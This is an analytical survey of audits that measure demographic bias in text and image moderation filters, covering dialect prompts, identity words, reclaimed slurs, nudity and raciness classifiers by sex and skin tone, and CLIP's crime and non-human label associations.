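The control still leaves open whether NSFW-T reacts to dialect or to casual writing. The original prompts read like a photographer's list of keywords. In the dialect versions, an unmade bed became "all messed up" and the lights on the train were "all glowing and stuff", phrases that Americans of any background might use. NSFW-T might have flagged the same requests in casual SAE, so that version would have been a useful third arm of the test. The matching by distance is also approximate, because CLIP is a different model from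 the one inside NSFW-T. Two prompts that are equally far from the original in CLIP's embedding space may not be equally far in the filter's.

Kim and colleagues also tested PromptGuard and Safe Latent Diffusion, two guardrails that steer the picture instead of refusing the request, on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. With PromptGuard, 20% of the pictures from harmless SAE prompts matched the request much less well. For the dialects, the rate was between 40% (Indian English) and 50% (Chicano English). The gap shrank when the team counted only larger drops in match, but it stayed above zero at every threshold. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the rate was below 1% in all six varieties. PromptGuard affected Indian English more than SAE, while NSFW-T handled the two alike, which suggests that PromptGuard responds to unfamiliar wording in general. The typo tests covered only the three text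 filters, so they can't confirm this.

The audit's main weakness is that a language model wrote the dialect. To check that the prompts kept their meaning, the team had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into SAE. A third model gave the back-translation and the original the same harm rating in 94.9% of pairs, and a fourth found the same content in 98.5%. This is good evidence that the dialect prompts still asked for the same pictures. But back-translation also removes any clumsy or stereotyped dialect, so the check cannot show whether anyone would write that way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim that the prompts represent any community's speech.

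*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) sorts dialect test sets by whether the African American English (AAE) or the Standard American English (SAE) version was written first. It counts AAE rewritten from SAE as not naturally occurring, even when native speakers do the rewriting. The paper's own test set, REAL-AAE, instead pairs text that AAE speakers wrote with SAE counterparts, and native speakers check the results. This method is harder to use in a safety audit. Published sets of harmful SAE prompts already have labels, whereas someone would have to find and label natural AAE, and annotators who see only the text tend to mark AAE as offensive too often.

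Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and Kim and colleagues could not test closed image products such as Midjourney. OpenAI's moderation service is only a partial stand-in for the filters inside those products. The audit is therefore strong evidence that a dialect can push harmless requests over a filter's threshold, but it gives little indication of how often this happens to people using current commercial generators.

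### Identity words in five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to commercial text moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft and to Jigsaw's Perspective between March and August 2024. They used four public datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless items, and examined text about eight groups of people.

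The results depended heavily on the kind of text. HateXplain consists of short posts, many with explicit insults, while ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
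| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Every service wrongly flagged at least four in ten harmless posts in HateXplain. On ToxiGen, most flagged few harmless sentences but missed a large share of the hateful ones. (OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% is probably a misprint. Its accuracy on this set was 70.3%, which implies that it missed about 54%, given equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences.) Thresholds explain some of these errors. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences but scored 0.83 at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

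Differences between groups were sometimes extreme. ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. Across services, filters tended to wrongly flag text about Black and LGBTQ people more often, and they often missed hate against disabled people.

Hartmann and colleagues warn against reading too much into such group rates, because the comparison assumes that the labels are right and that the sentences about each group are equally difficult. If one group's sentences include more borderline cases, its error rates will be worse even if the service ignores identity. They therefore also ran a matched test, in which they took sentences that mentioned a marginalised group, replaced only the identity word with one for the dominant group, such as "Black" with "white", and compared the two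 scores. This gave 25,738 pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain.

The identity word raised the score for most of the marginalised groups, though often only slightly. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ people, for whom it appeared in every service and both sets of sentences. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ label. Words for women and Black people had small effects, and words for Latino people often lowered the score. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to words for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

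Google's service had wrongly flagged so much text about Muslims that Hartmann and colleagues expected the identity word to have a large effect, but they found none in the matched test. They suggest that other words in those sentences triggered the flags. A developer who relied on the group rates alone would have tried to fix how the service handles the wrong words.

Two team members also read 928 wrongful flags and 1,086 missed harms from HateXplain and ToxiGen, with estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 6% to 27% of the wrongful flags, depending on the service. Counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate, made up 6% to 9%. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's wrongful flags, 6% of Amazon's, 4% of Microsoft's and none of Google's or Perspective's. Implicit hate, which belittles a group without slurs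 or open abuse, was the largest or second-largest category of missed harms for every service (19% to 28%).

Each of these figures is a share of the mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often a service flags counter-speech. The two readers also disagreed with some of the original labels. They judged 13% of the sentences that Perspective had supposedly flagged wrongly to be hateful, and 12% of the sentences labeled hateful that OpenAI's service had missed to be harmless.

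One would expect this pattern from systems that rely heavily on identity words. They are more likely to flag harmless text that contains such a word and to miss hate that does not. The services may have improved since, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind its moderation service. Jigsaw is retiring Perspective.

### When the user states an identity

Chat models can also refuse requests without a separate filter, and a user's stated identity can affect those refusals. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia. In some runs, the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the others, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or SAE.

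Of the two models, Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the Black user than the white user, and Qwen 3 never refused anyone. But about 98% of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Only 38 were policy blocks, and the white user received 15 of them, more than any other user. Evasions still leave a Black user without an answer, so the difference matters, but it is weak evidence that a safety rule reacts to the word "Black".

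Haq and Saldías also report that instructions in dialect drew far fewer refusals than stated identities, and they interpret this as dialect weakening the model's safeguards. For AAE, their counts support a simpler explanation, that the biography mattered most. The AAE instruction drew 116 evasions and the SAE instruction 95, while the Black user with a biography drew 630. Each dialect also had only one version of the instruction, so the comparison is weak evidence about the dialect as a whole.

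### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a hard case for matched tests because their meaning depends on who is speaking. The same post can be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider. A filter given only the text must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, turned this into a matched test with human annotators. They collected 100 texts for each of three slurs (the n-word, an anti-gay slur and the b-word) and recruited 21 people from the communities that have reclaimed them. The annotators judged each text twice, considering whether they would report it as hate speech if its author belonged to the group and if the author did not.

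The annotators agreed little with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the b-word. Knowing that the author belonged to the group barely raised agreement on whether to report a text, which was 0.18 for authors inside the group and 0.15 for outsiders. In interviews, annotators traced their views to family and personal history. Perspective's scores generally fitted their answers better when they imagined an outsider as the author, so in effect it scored texts as if the speaker were hostile.

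The sample is small, and Chance and colleagues recruited it through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, so they do not claim that it represents the wider communities. Still, anyone who hopes to fix a filter by hiring annotators from the affected group has a problem if those annotators disagree, because a majority vote hides a real difference of opinion.

In November 2026, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang 2026) tested eight newer systems on the same 300 texts, with Perspective for comparison. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's current moderation model, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2. The other four were general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o. Each system either classified the slur as reclaimed or derogatory, or gave a safety verdict that the researchers converted into one of those labels.

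No system agreed reliably with the majority of annotators. Across all three slurs, agreement scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was highest for the b-word, which people well outside the group that reclaimed it now use casually, and lowest for the n-word, for which almost every score was negative. About 59% of the texts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

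WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and nearly every derogatory one. It seems to respond to the slur regardless of the rest of the text. This is the audit's firmest result because it does not depend on how the annotators voted. WildGuard's makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, so the audit shows what happens if a platform reuses it for social media posts, which is a realistic mistake.

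The agreement scores call for more caution. The annotators hardly agreed with one another about the n-word, so no system could have matched their majority closely and consistently. They also had information that the systems lacked. For the question about reclamation, they had instructions to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt for the language models did not mention the author. The longer prompt added that assumption and the definitions, and four of the six systems that could use it improved.

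The improvement had a drawback in at least one system. ShieldGemma takes its policy as text, and when Chance and Chang added that reclaimed language was not a violation, its score fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory uses, so some real abuse would drop below the threshold. The researchers could not try such a change with LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard.

### How a test set can create a gap

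Reclaimed slurs can also make a filter look biased against a group in a test, even if it treats the same sentence equally for everyone. Suppose a filter flags 40% of harmless sentences that contain a reclaimed slur and 2% of other harmless sentences, whichever group they mention. The test set has 100 harmless sentences about group A, 20 of which contain reclaimed slurs, and 100 about group B, none of which do. The filter will flag about 9.6% of the sentences about group A and 2% of those about group B. Anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that mentioning group A makes a sentence almost five times as likely to be flagged.

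HateCheck has this structure. Of its 553 sentence patterns that mention a group, 421 appear in identical form for all seven groups. The other 132 exist only for some groups, and 81 of them test reclaimed slurs. Wang and Song reran the comparison on the 421 shared patterns and found the smaller excess of 3.6 percentage points for Black people. Only 96 of the shared patterns are harmless, so that excess amounts to three or four sentences. A test this small can rule out a large gap between groups but could easily miss a modest one.

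The matched result does not measure how much people are burdened by the way filters handle reclaimed slurs. A matched test leaves out sentences with reclaimed slurs because they have no counterpart for a group that has no slur to reclaim, so a filter that blocked every one of them could still get a perfect score. To estimate the burden on Black users, an auditor needs a sample that resembles what they post, including the slurs. The raw HateCheck rate doesn't measure this burden either, because the number of slur sentences in the set was chosen to test a function, not to match real conversation.

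Counter-speech raises a similar issue. One model in the study, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate to challenge it, and these mistakes were spread evenly over the groups. People who are often targets of hate presumably quote it more than others do, so a filter with equal error rates on these sentences could still silence them more.

### Missed hate against women

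The gap in missed hate remained in matched tests. Wang and Song tested four language models from Chinese developers, all of which scored at least 95% on HateCheck when hateful and harmless sentences counted equally. In sentences that were identical except for the group named, Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hate against women than for hate against other groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. Hy4 missed about 9% of the hateful sentences when they were about women (30 of 325) and an average of about 1% when they were about another group. The gap was 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and too small to distinguish from zero for MiniMax.

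Because the wording is the same for every group, the mix of sentences can't be the cause. An older type of classifier had the same weakness in 2021, missing hate against women at about twice the rate for other groups, so the problem has persisted through a complete change of technology. In unmatched tests of commercial services, however, Hartmann and colleagues found that text about women was among the best handled. The two studies tested different systems, but the contrast may also come from the unmatched datasets, if their examples of hate against women more often contain an obvious insult.

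The models also had to give a short reason for each decision, and Wang and Song compared the reasons for the same sentence about different groups. In 22 of Hy4's 30 misses, the reason described the hostility towards women as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, or denied that it targeted a group. The reason for the same sentence about another group cited that group's protected status. A model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached the decision, and Wang and Song treat them only as the criteria the model states. The reasons are still useful to a platform, because its moderators would read them next to the verdict.

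The researchers tried telling the models that women are a protected group by adding to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4 had already missed somewhat more hate against immigrants than against other groups, and adding the definition, which does not list immigrants, raised that excess from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's stated reason for letting these additional sentences through was that immigrants were not among the protected groups.

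## Tests of image filters for nudity and violence

An auditor can test a text filter by changing a single word in a sentence. Photographs are harder to match, because a picture of a woman and a picture of a man usually also differ in clothing, pose, framing and background. Auditors of image filters therefore often take photographs that ought to be harmless, sort them by the people in them, and compare the share the filter flags in each group. Every flag counts as a mistake, so this share is the false positive rate. But one group's pictures may still be more revealing than another's, and a test without harmful pictures can't measure how often the filter misses them.

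### Harmless photographs of women and men

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three classifiers that researchers had already used to clean image collections or check generated pictures. One is a conventional neural network that scores each picture in five categories and flags it if the pornography score exceeds 0.7. Another is LAION's NSFW detector, which passes CLIP's numerical summary of a picture to a small network trained on about 242,000 examples and also flags scores above 0.7. LAION offered this detector to people who wanted to filter its collection of five billion images, but did not use it to filter the collection itself.

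Stable Diffusion's safety checker has no training of its own. It compares CLIP's summary of the picture with summaries of 17 unsafe concepts that its makers have not disclosed, and returns a black image if any is too close.

The test pictures came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a collection of captioned photographs that software gathered from the web, and MSCOCO, a smaller captioned collection that researchers use to train object recognition systems. Annotators had already recorded the apparent sex and skin tone of the people in both, and their apparent age in GCC. Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everyone belonged to the same group, which left between 11,000 and 12,000 from each collection for the comparison of women and men. As a control, they added 11,685 photographs without people.

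| Share of harmless pictures flagged | No people | GCC: women | GCC: men | MSCOCO: women | MSCOCO: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 0.09% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's detector | 0.01% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 1.1% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

(For the conventional network, the paper prints a control rate of 0.397%, but the 10 pictures it flagged come to 0.086% of the set.)

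LAION's detector flagged only one picture without people. In GCC it flagged about 750 of the 4,037 pictures of women and about 47 of the 7,069 pictures of men, so the rate for women was about 28 times the rate for men. The paper's total for this set is about 40 flags higher than these rates imply, but even if all the extra flags were on pictures of men, the rate for men would be only 1.2%.

Stable Diffusion's checker, the only one of the three from an image generator, treated the sexes almost equally on MSCOCO and had a modest gap on GCC. The 18.5% figure is for a data-cleaning tool, so it is a poor guide to what Stable Diffusion's users experienced. They may still have lost more pictures of women, because the generator tends to draw women with more skin exposed, as Doh and colleagues found.

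LAION's detector flagged women 3.6 times as often in GCC as in MSCOCO, while its rate for men hardly changed. Leu and colleagues suggest that GCC, with its looser collection method, contains more pictures that resemble NSFW material. If those are mostly pictures of women in swimwear or fashion shots, the photographs explain part of the gap between women and men in GCC. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the researchers found that most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them had features that people associate with women or did not conform to gender norms.

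### Skin tone and age

The same audit compared people by skin tone and age.

| GCC pictures | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Age 0–14 | Age 15–29 | Age 30–64 | Age 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pictures | 8,607 | 1,048 | 745 | 2,535 | 2,980 | 223 |
| Conventional network | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LAION's detector | 8.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 5.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

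All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often, including on MSCOCO. The rates for darker-skinned people are based on very few mistakes, one flagged picture for the conventional network and about 20 for LAION's detector. Leu and colleagues urge caution because the sets have about eight times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people. The audit also looked at one attribute at a time, so if the pictures of darker-skinned people included a smaller share of women, LAION's detector would flag them less often for that reason alone. This can't explain much of the gap for Stable Diffusion's checker, which flagged lighter-skinned people three times as often in GCC but women only 1.3 times as often as men.

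A filter that wrongly flags fewer pictures of darker-skinned people might also miss more harmful pictures, as with the older skin detectors that Xu, Sarkar and Abbott tested. Leu and colleagues could not check this because they had no harmful pictures.

Younger people received more wrongful flags than older people overall, but the pattern depended on the classifier. LAION's detector flagged 12.3% of pictures of people aged 15 to 29 and only 1.2% of those of children, while Stable Diffusion's checker flagged children most. Many of the flagged children were babies who were naked or in nappies, so exposed skin probably contributed. Stable Diffusion's checker also flagged people over 65 more often than middle-aged adults, though with only 13 flagged pictures this could be chance.

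### What sets the classifiers off

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of a picture affected each classifier's score. For the two classifiers built on CLIP, they repeatedly hid random parts of the picture and counted a region as important if the score tended to drop when it was hidden. For the conventional network, they calculated each region's influence from the network's internal signals.

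The maps for LAION's detector centred on faces in almost every picture, even the more revealing ones. In one picture, the detector responded to a woman's face even though the man beside her had far more skin exposed. The conventional network also reacted to women's faces, as well as to hands and people eating. Stable Diffusion's checker responded less to faces and more to objects. It flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts (the doughnuts because of their holes), which suggests that some of its 17 secret concepts describe similar shapes.

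If a classifier has learned to treat a woman's face as evidence of pornography, it can flag her even when she is fully clothed. This would also explain why so many of the flagged women were doing nothing unusual. However, the maps are a selection of examples, and the paper gives no count of how often each region triggered a flag. A highlighted face could also mean that the detector is responding to close-up portraits, which are more common in pictures of women.

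Leu and colleagues did not measure how often the classifiers missed harmful images, partly because reliable collections of NSFW images are scarce and partly because downloading them raises ethical problems. They also tested each classifier at only one threshold. LAION's detector might catch far more pornography than the others, and a higher threshold could then remove many of its wrongful flags with little loss in detection. It might also make as many mistakes by missing pornography, and the audit can't distinguish these cases.

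### When the gap vanishes or reverses

Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, reused the annotated GCC photographs to test newer systems. They compared classifiers that work by similarity, like Stable Diffusion's checker, with vision-language models that receive instructions, decide whether to remove a picture and give reasons in text. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, while two others removed pictures of women more often. Models that reasoned about their decisions were not consistently fairer, but a human reviewer could check their written reasons.

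All the models were tested on the same photographs, so differences between the pictures of women and men can't explain why the gap changes direction from model to model. At least some of the gap must come from the models or their instructions. Its direction doesn't show its size, though, and a model that is slightly stricter with men would be a much smaller problem than LAION's detector.

The instructions matter because policies often differ by sex, as SafeVision's definitions do. One moderation policy in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026) lists visible female nipples as nudity and has no equivalent entry for men. The policy also covers female nipples hidden by stickers or body paint. Rewriting such a rule may not be enough, because models don't always follow the rules they are given. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a guardrail trained to apply whatever policy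 appears in its prompt. The guardrail was right in 74% of tests in which the rules changed, compared with 65% for a general-purpose model.

Art is a good test of nudity filters because the pictures show naked people, so the filter has to judge more than the amount of skin. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran three open classifiers on 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection. They added 143 contemporary works that platforms had censored, from the campaign group Don't Delete Art, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. They treated all the art as safe, so any flag on it counted as an error.

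| Classifier | Pornography caught | Censored art flagged | Female nudes flagged (WikiArt) | Male nudes flagged (WikiArt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 95.8% | 34.7% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| OpenNSFW2 (Yahoo's model) | 94.7% | 47.9% | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| Private Detector (from the dating app Bumble) | 72.2% | 21.5% | 7.7% | 4.5% |

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones. Yahoo's model flagged male nudes very slightly more often overall, but this varied with the age of the art. It flagged 55.7% of male nudes and 45.5% of female ones in works from 1800 to 1850, compared with 42.0% of male nudes and 50.8% of female ones in works from before 1800. The widest relative gap was in art made since 2000, where NudeNet flagged 7.9% of female nudes and 1.0% of male ones.

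Unlike Leu and colleagues, Riccio and colleagues could also measure how much pornography the filters missed. Private Detector flagged the least art but missed 28% of the pornography, and Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is simply more permissive about nudity. NudeNet did almost as well on WikiArt and missed only 4% of the pornography. They don't report missed pornography separately for women and men.

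The study's three classifiers agreed in flagging 81 of the WikiArt works, and 93% of these show at least one female body. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the collection has four times as many female nudes as male ones. A filter that ignored sex would flag about 80% female nudes. Some painters also pose women more erotically than men, and the study did not match works for pose.

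Image filters don't always penalise women. Of the six purpose-built classifiers in the two 2024 studies, five flagged women more often on at least one set of pictures, and none was clearly harsher on men overall. The gap ranged from nothing to a factor of 28. Among the models that Zawadzka and Głomb tested, either sex could fare worse. A developer therefore can't know the size or direction of the gap without testing the filter at the threshold and with the policy that it will use.

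### Commercial scores for "raciness"

Social platforms often want to limit pictures that are suggestive but not explicit, and technology companies sell classifiers that score this "raciness". The Guardian's investigation *There Is No Standard* (2023) tested services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photographs of people in underwear, exercising, or undergoing medical examinations with partial nudity.

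The reporters compared a photograph of two women in underwear with one of men in underwear. Microsoft's service gave the women a 96% score for raciness and the men 14%. The services also flagged photographs from the US National Cancer Institute that demonstrate a breast examination. Google's service gave one of these the highest possible raciness score, Microsoft's classified it as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Microsoft's service also classified a picture of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence.

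These examples show that the services made serious mistakes, but not how often, because the article gives scores for individual pictures and no error rate for the whole set. Pictures of women and men in underwear can also differ in pose and lighting, and the article doesn't explain how the reporters matched them. The medical pictures are more convincing because any reasonable person would call them harmless, although there is no equally common examination of men to compare them with.

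In the most tightly controlled test, Gianluca Mauro, one of the two reporters, photographed himself bare-chested in long trousers, and Microsoft's service scored the picture below 22% for raciness. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra and was 99% when he held the bra next to his body instead. His body was the same in each picture, and wearing the bra covered skin that had been bare, so the service can't have been responding to nudity. It had learned to associate bras with sexual content. Filtering based on this association affects women almost exclusively, even though it doesn't explicitly refer to any group.

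Mauro also tested how many views pictures got on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In 2021, a post with a photograph of two women in tube tops got 29 views in an hour, while his posts typically got about 1,000. The same text with a different picture got 849. In another test, the photograph of the women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and the one of the men got 655.

Gaps this large are unlikely to be ordinary variation, but the raciness score may not have caused them. A feed ranks posts on many signals, including how the first few viewers respond, and Mauro made only two comparisons. The Guardian suggests that biased classifiers may help explain "shadowbanning", in which a platform quietly limits a post's reach. LinkedIn's spokesperson, Fred Han, said that the company uses automated techniques, human review and reports from members to remove content, but did not say in the statement whether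 it used Microsoft's score.

Google responded that its classifiers were improving and that this was a complex, evolving area. Amazon said that its service only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate, which shifts responsibility to customers, some of whom may act on the labels automatically. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, disputed the main finding and said initial results did not suggest that wrongful flags were disproportionately common for women. The Guardian's examples can't refute this claim about rates, but Crampton's quoted reply includes no rates either. Microsoft had meanwhile replaced a demonstration page that let anyone test a picture with one that required an account and some code.

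Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, suggested to the Guardian that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures and saw women's workouts as racy and men's as fitness. No outside evidence confirms this. In the ratings that Rastogi and colleagues collected, women marked slightly more generated images as harmful than men did, which if anything counts against her explanation, though rating harm is different from rating raciness. The services have probably changed since 2023, so the scores describe commercial filters at that time and not current ones.

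### Nationality

*'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), by the German broadcaster DW, used the same Google service to analyse more than 20,000 images and websites from searches such as "Brazilian women" and "German women". In searches for Brazilian and Dominican women, the service marked over 40% of the pictures as likely to be racy, compared with 5% for German women and 4% for American women. Google's definition of "racy" includes skimpy or sheer clothing, provocative poses and close-ups of sensitive body areas.

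Most of this difference in flag rates probably came from the pictures that the search engine returned. The clearest evidence is that an English search for "Brazilian women" returned 41 racy pictures out of 100, while the same phrase in Portuguese returned 9 with the same classifier. English-language pages about Brazilian women are evidently more sexualised than Portuguese ones. DW also found that 61 of the first 100 results for "Ukrainian women" led to sites with objectifying content, such as agencies for mail-order brides, compared with 16 for German women.

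DW's reporters reviewed every picture that the service had marked as racy and judged the results good enough to use, though they acknowledged that the software has its own biases. They did not apply the same check to unmarked pictures, so the study can't show whether the service missed racy pictures of some nationalities more often than others. Google acknowledged that the search results reflected negative stereotypes from the web, and said the problem disproportionately affected women and women of colour.

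A search page that hid everything marked racy would remove about ten times the share of results for Brazilian women as for American women, even if every mark were correct. The remaining results would also be less stereotyped than the hidden ones. An unequal flag rate could in this case improve how a group appears, provided that ordinary photographs of its members score no higher than other people's, which DW didn't test.

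### Body size and dress

The evidence for the common belief that filters treat larger bodies more harshly is anecdotal. BuzzFeed News' *Influencers Say Instagram Is Biased Against Plus-Size Bodies* quotes several influencers who saw a pattern in what platforms removed, and the singer Lizzo complained that TikTok had taken down a video of her in a bikini while similar videos of thinner women stayed up. The article also reports that there is "no hard data" on whether pictures of plus-size people are flagged more often. Body Liberation Photos, which sells size-inclusive stock photographs, reported that a customer had found its pictures blurred as inappropriate in Google's image results. This is a first-hand account of a wrongful flag, but there was no matching search for pictures of thin people.

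Riccio and colleagues point out that early nudity detectors measured the share of skin-coloured pixels in a picture, and that a larger person in a bikini shows more skin in the same frame. Such a detector could flag that person and pass a thin person in the same bikini. Neural networks have largely replaced these detectors, and nobody has shown that the networks have the same problem. The audits described so far can't test for this because the GCC annotations record age, sex, skin tone, ethnicity, emotion and activity, but not body size.

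The closest controlled study, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), compared the text that several models produced for images that differed in the social group of the person shown. The words it lists for Black women include "busty", "curvy" and "full-figured". This suggests that the models associate Black women with descriptions of their bodies, but the study did not test any filter, and a model may describe a body without judging the picture unsafe.

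Mauro's test with a bra is the only one in these studies that changed the clothing while keeping the person the same. It covered one garment on one man, so it is strong evidence only about Microsoft's service at that time. Dress could matter more widely because of how services define their categories. An older version of Sightengine's *Nudity Detection*, a commercial service, listed women in bikinis, women in lingerie, suggestive necklines, and miniskirts or suggestive shorts as separate kinds of partial nudity. Its only category for men was a bare chest. Customers who blocked all partial nudity would block shirtless men, but also women in ordinary summer clothes. None of these tests examined headscarves or other religious dress.

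### Weapons and crime

In the best-known test of a weapon label, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the research group AlgorithmWatch found in April 2020 that Google's image service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person with a hand-held thermometer "gun", but labelled a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device" (Kayser-Bril, 2020, *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*).

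The two pictures could have differed in other ways, but a further test removed most of that doubt. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that the service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun" and the same hand with a light overlay as "tool". The test used a single picture, so it doesn't show how often the error occurred or whether an overlay on another picture would have produced the opposite change.

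Google apologised and called the result unacceptable, but said its investigation had also found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones. It then adjusted the confidence scores so that the service shows "gun" only when it is very certain. This in effect raises the threshold, so the service will also miss more real guns. If the service still gives a thermometer a higher gun score in a dark hand than in a light one, the gap remains but shows up less often.

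OpenAI tested CLIP for similar associations before the model was widely used in filters. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports the experiment, and *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) discusses it at more length. The team gave CLIP 10,000 face photographs from FairFace, a set labelled by race, sex and age, and had it choose the best of 21 descriptions for each. Fourteen descriptions combined race and sex, such as Black women. Four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three were about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). Because the pictures show only faces, any crime or non-human label was wrong.

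| Faces | Given a crime label | Given a non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave crime labels to white and Indian faces more often than to Black ones, and to men (16.5%) more often than to women (9.8%). Black faces were by far the most likely to get a non-human label. Each face got only one label, so a Black face labelled "gorilla" could not also count as "criminal", and crime labels for Black faces might have been more common without the non-human labels. Black and white faces got one of the two kinds of label at similar rates (30.8% and 30.4%), but the mistakes differed greatly in how degrading they were.

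CLIP initially gave a crime or non-human label to 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19. When Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to the list of labels, the share fell to 14.7% for the same pictures. Any developer can build a filter by giving CLIP a list of labels, and can therefore create or halve a group difference without noticing. The experiment also differs from a real moderation system, which would usually score a picture for violence and would not have to choose between a person's race and the word "thief".

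Later studies of such associations differ in their findings on race. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared CLIP-type models trained on 400 million LAION images with models trained on 2 billion. Each model divided a total score of 1 among several labels for each face. With the larger training set, the average share for "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65 for Black men and from 0.22 to 0.45 for Black women. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) found that a model that predicts hashtags chose "#mugshot" 7 times for people with the lightest skin and once for people with the darkest. Counts that small are weak evidence of bias in either direction, but they are a reason not to assume which group a model will link with crime.

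Larger models might not fix the problem. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that larger models were more confident in harmful labels, and that better performance on standard tests didn't reliably reduce the differences by age, gender and skin tone. Models can also describe violent details that aren't in the image. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) gave models parallel images that varied the person's race and gender. For one scene, mPLUG-Owl wrongly described a handgun in the version with a Black man and a knife in the version with a white woman. It described every version as threatening, but mentioned gang violence only for the Black man.

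All of these tests examine general-purpose models that filters might build on. No audit since 2025 appears to give a violence filter's error rates by ethnicity. The closest recent figures come from *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), in which an image editor refused 79.3% of requests to make a person look Black and criminal and 17.3% of requests to make a person look Black and innocent. These figures don't measure how a classifier would judge a photograph of a real Black man holding a phone.

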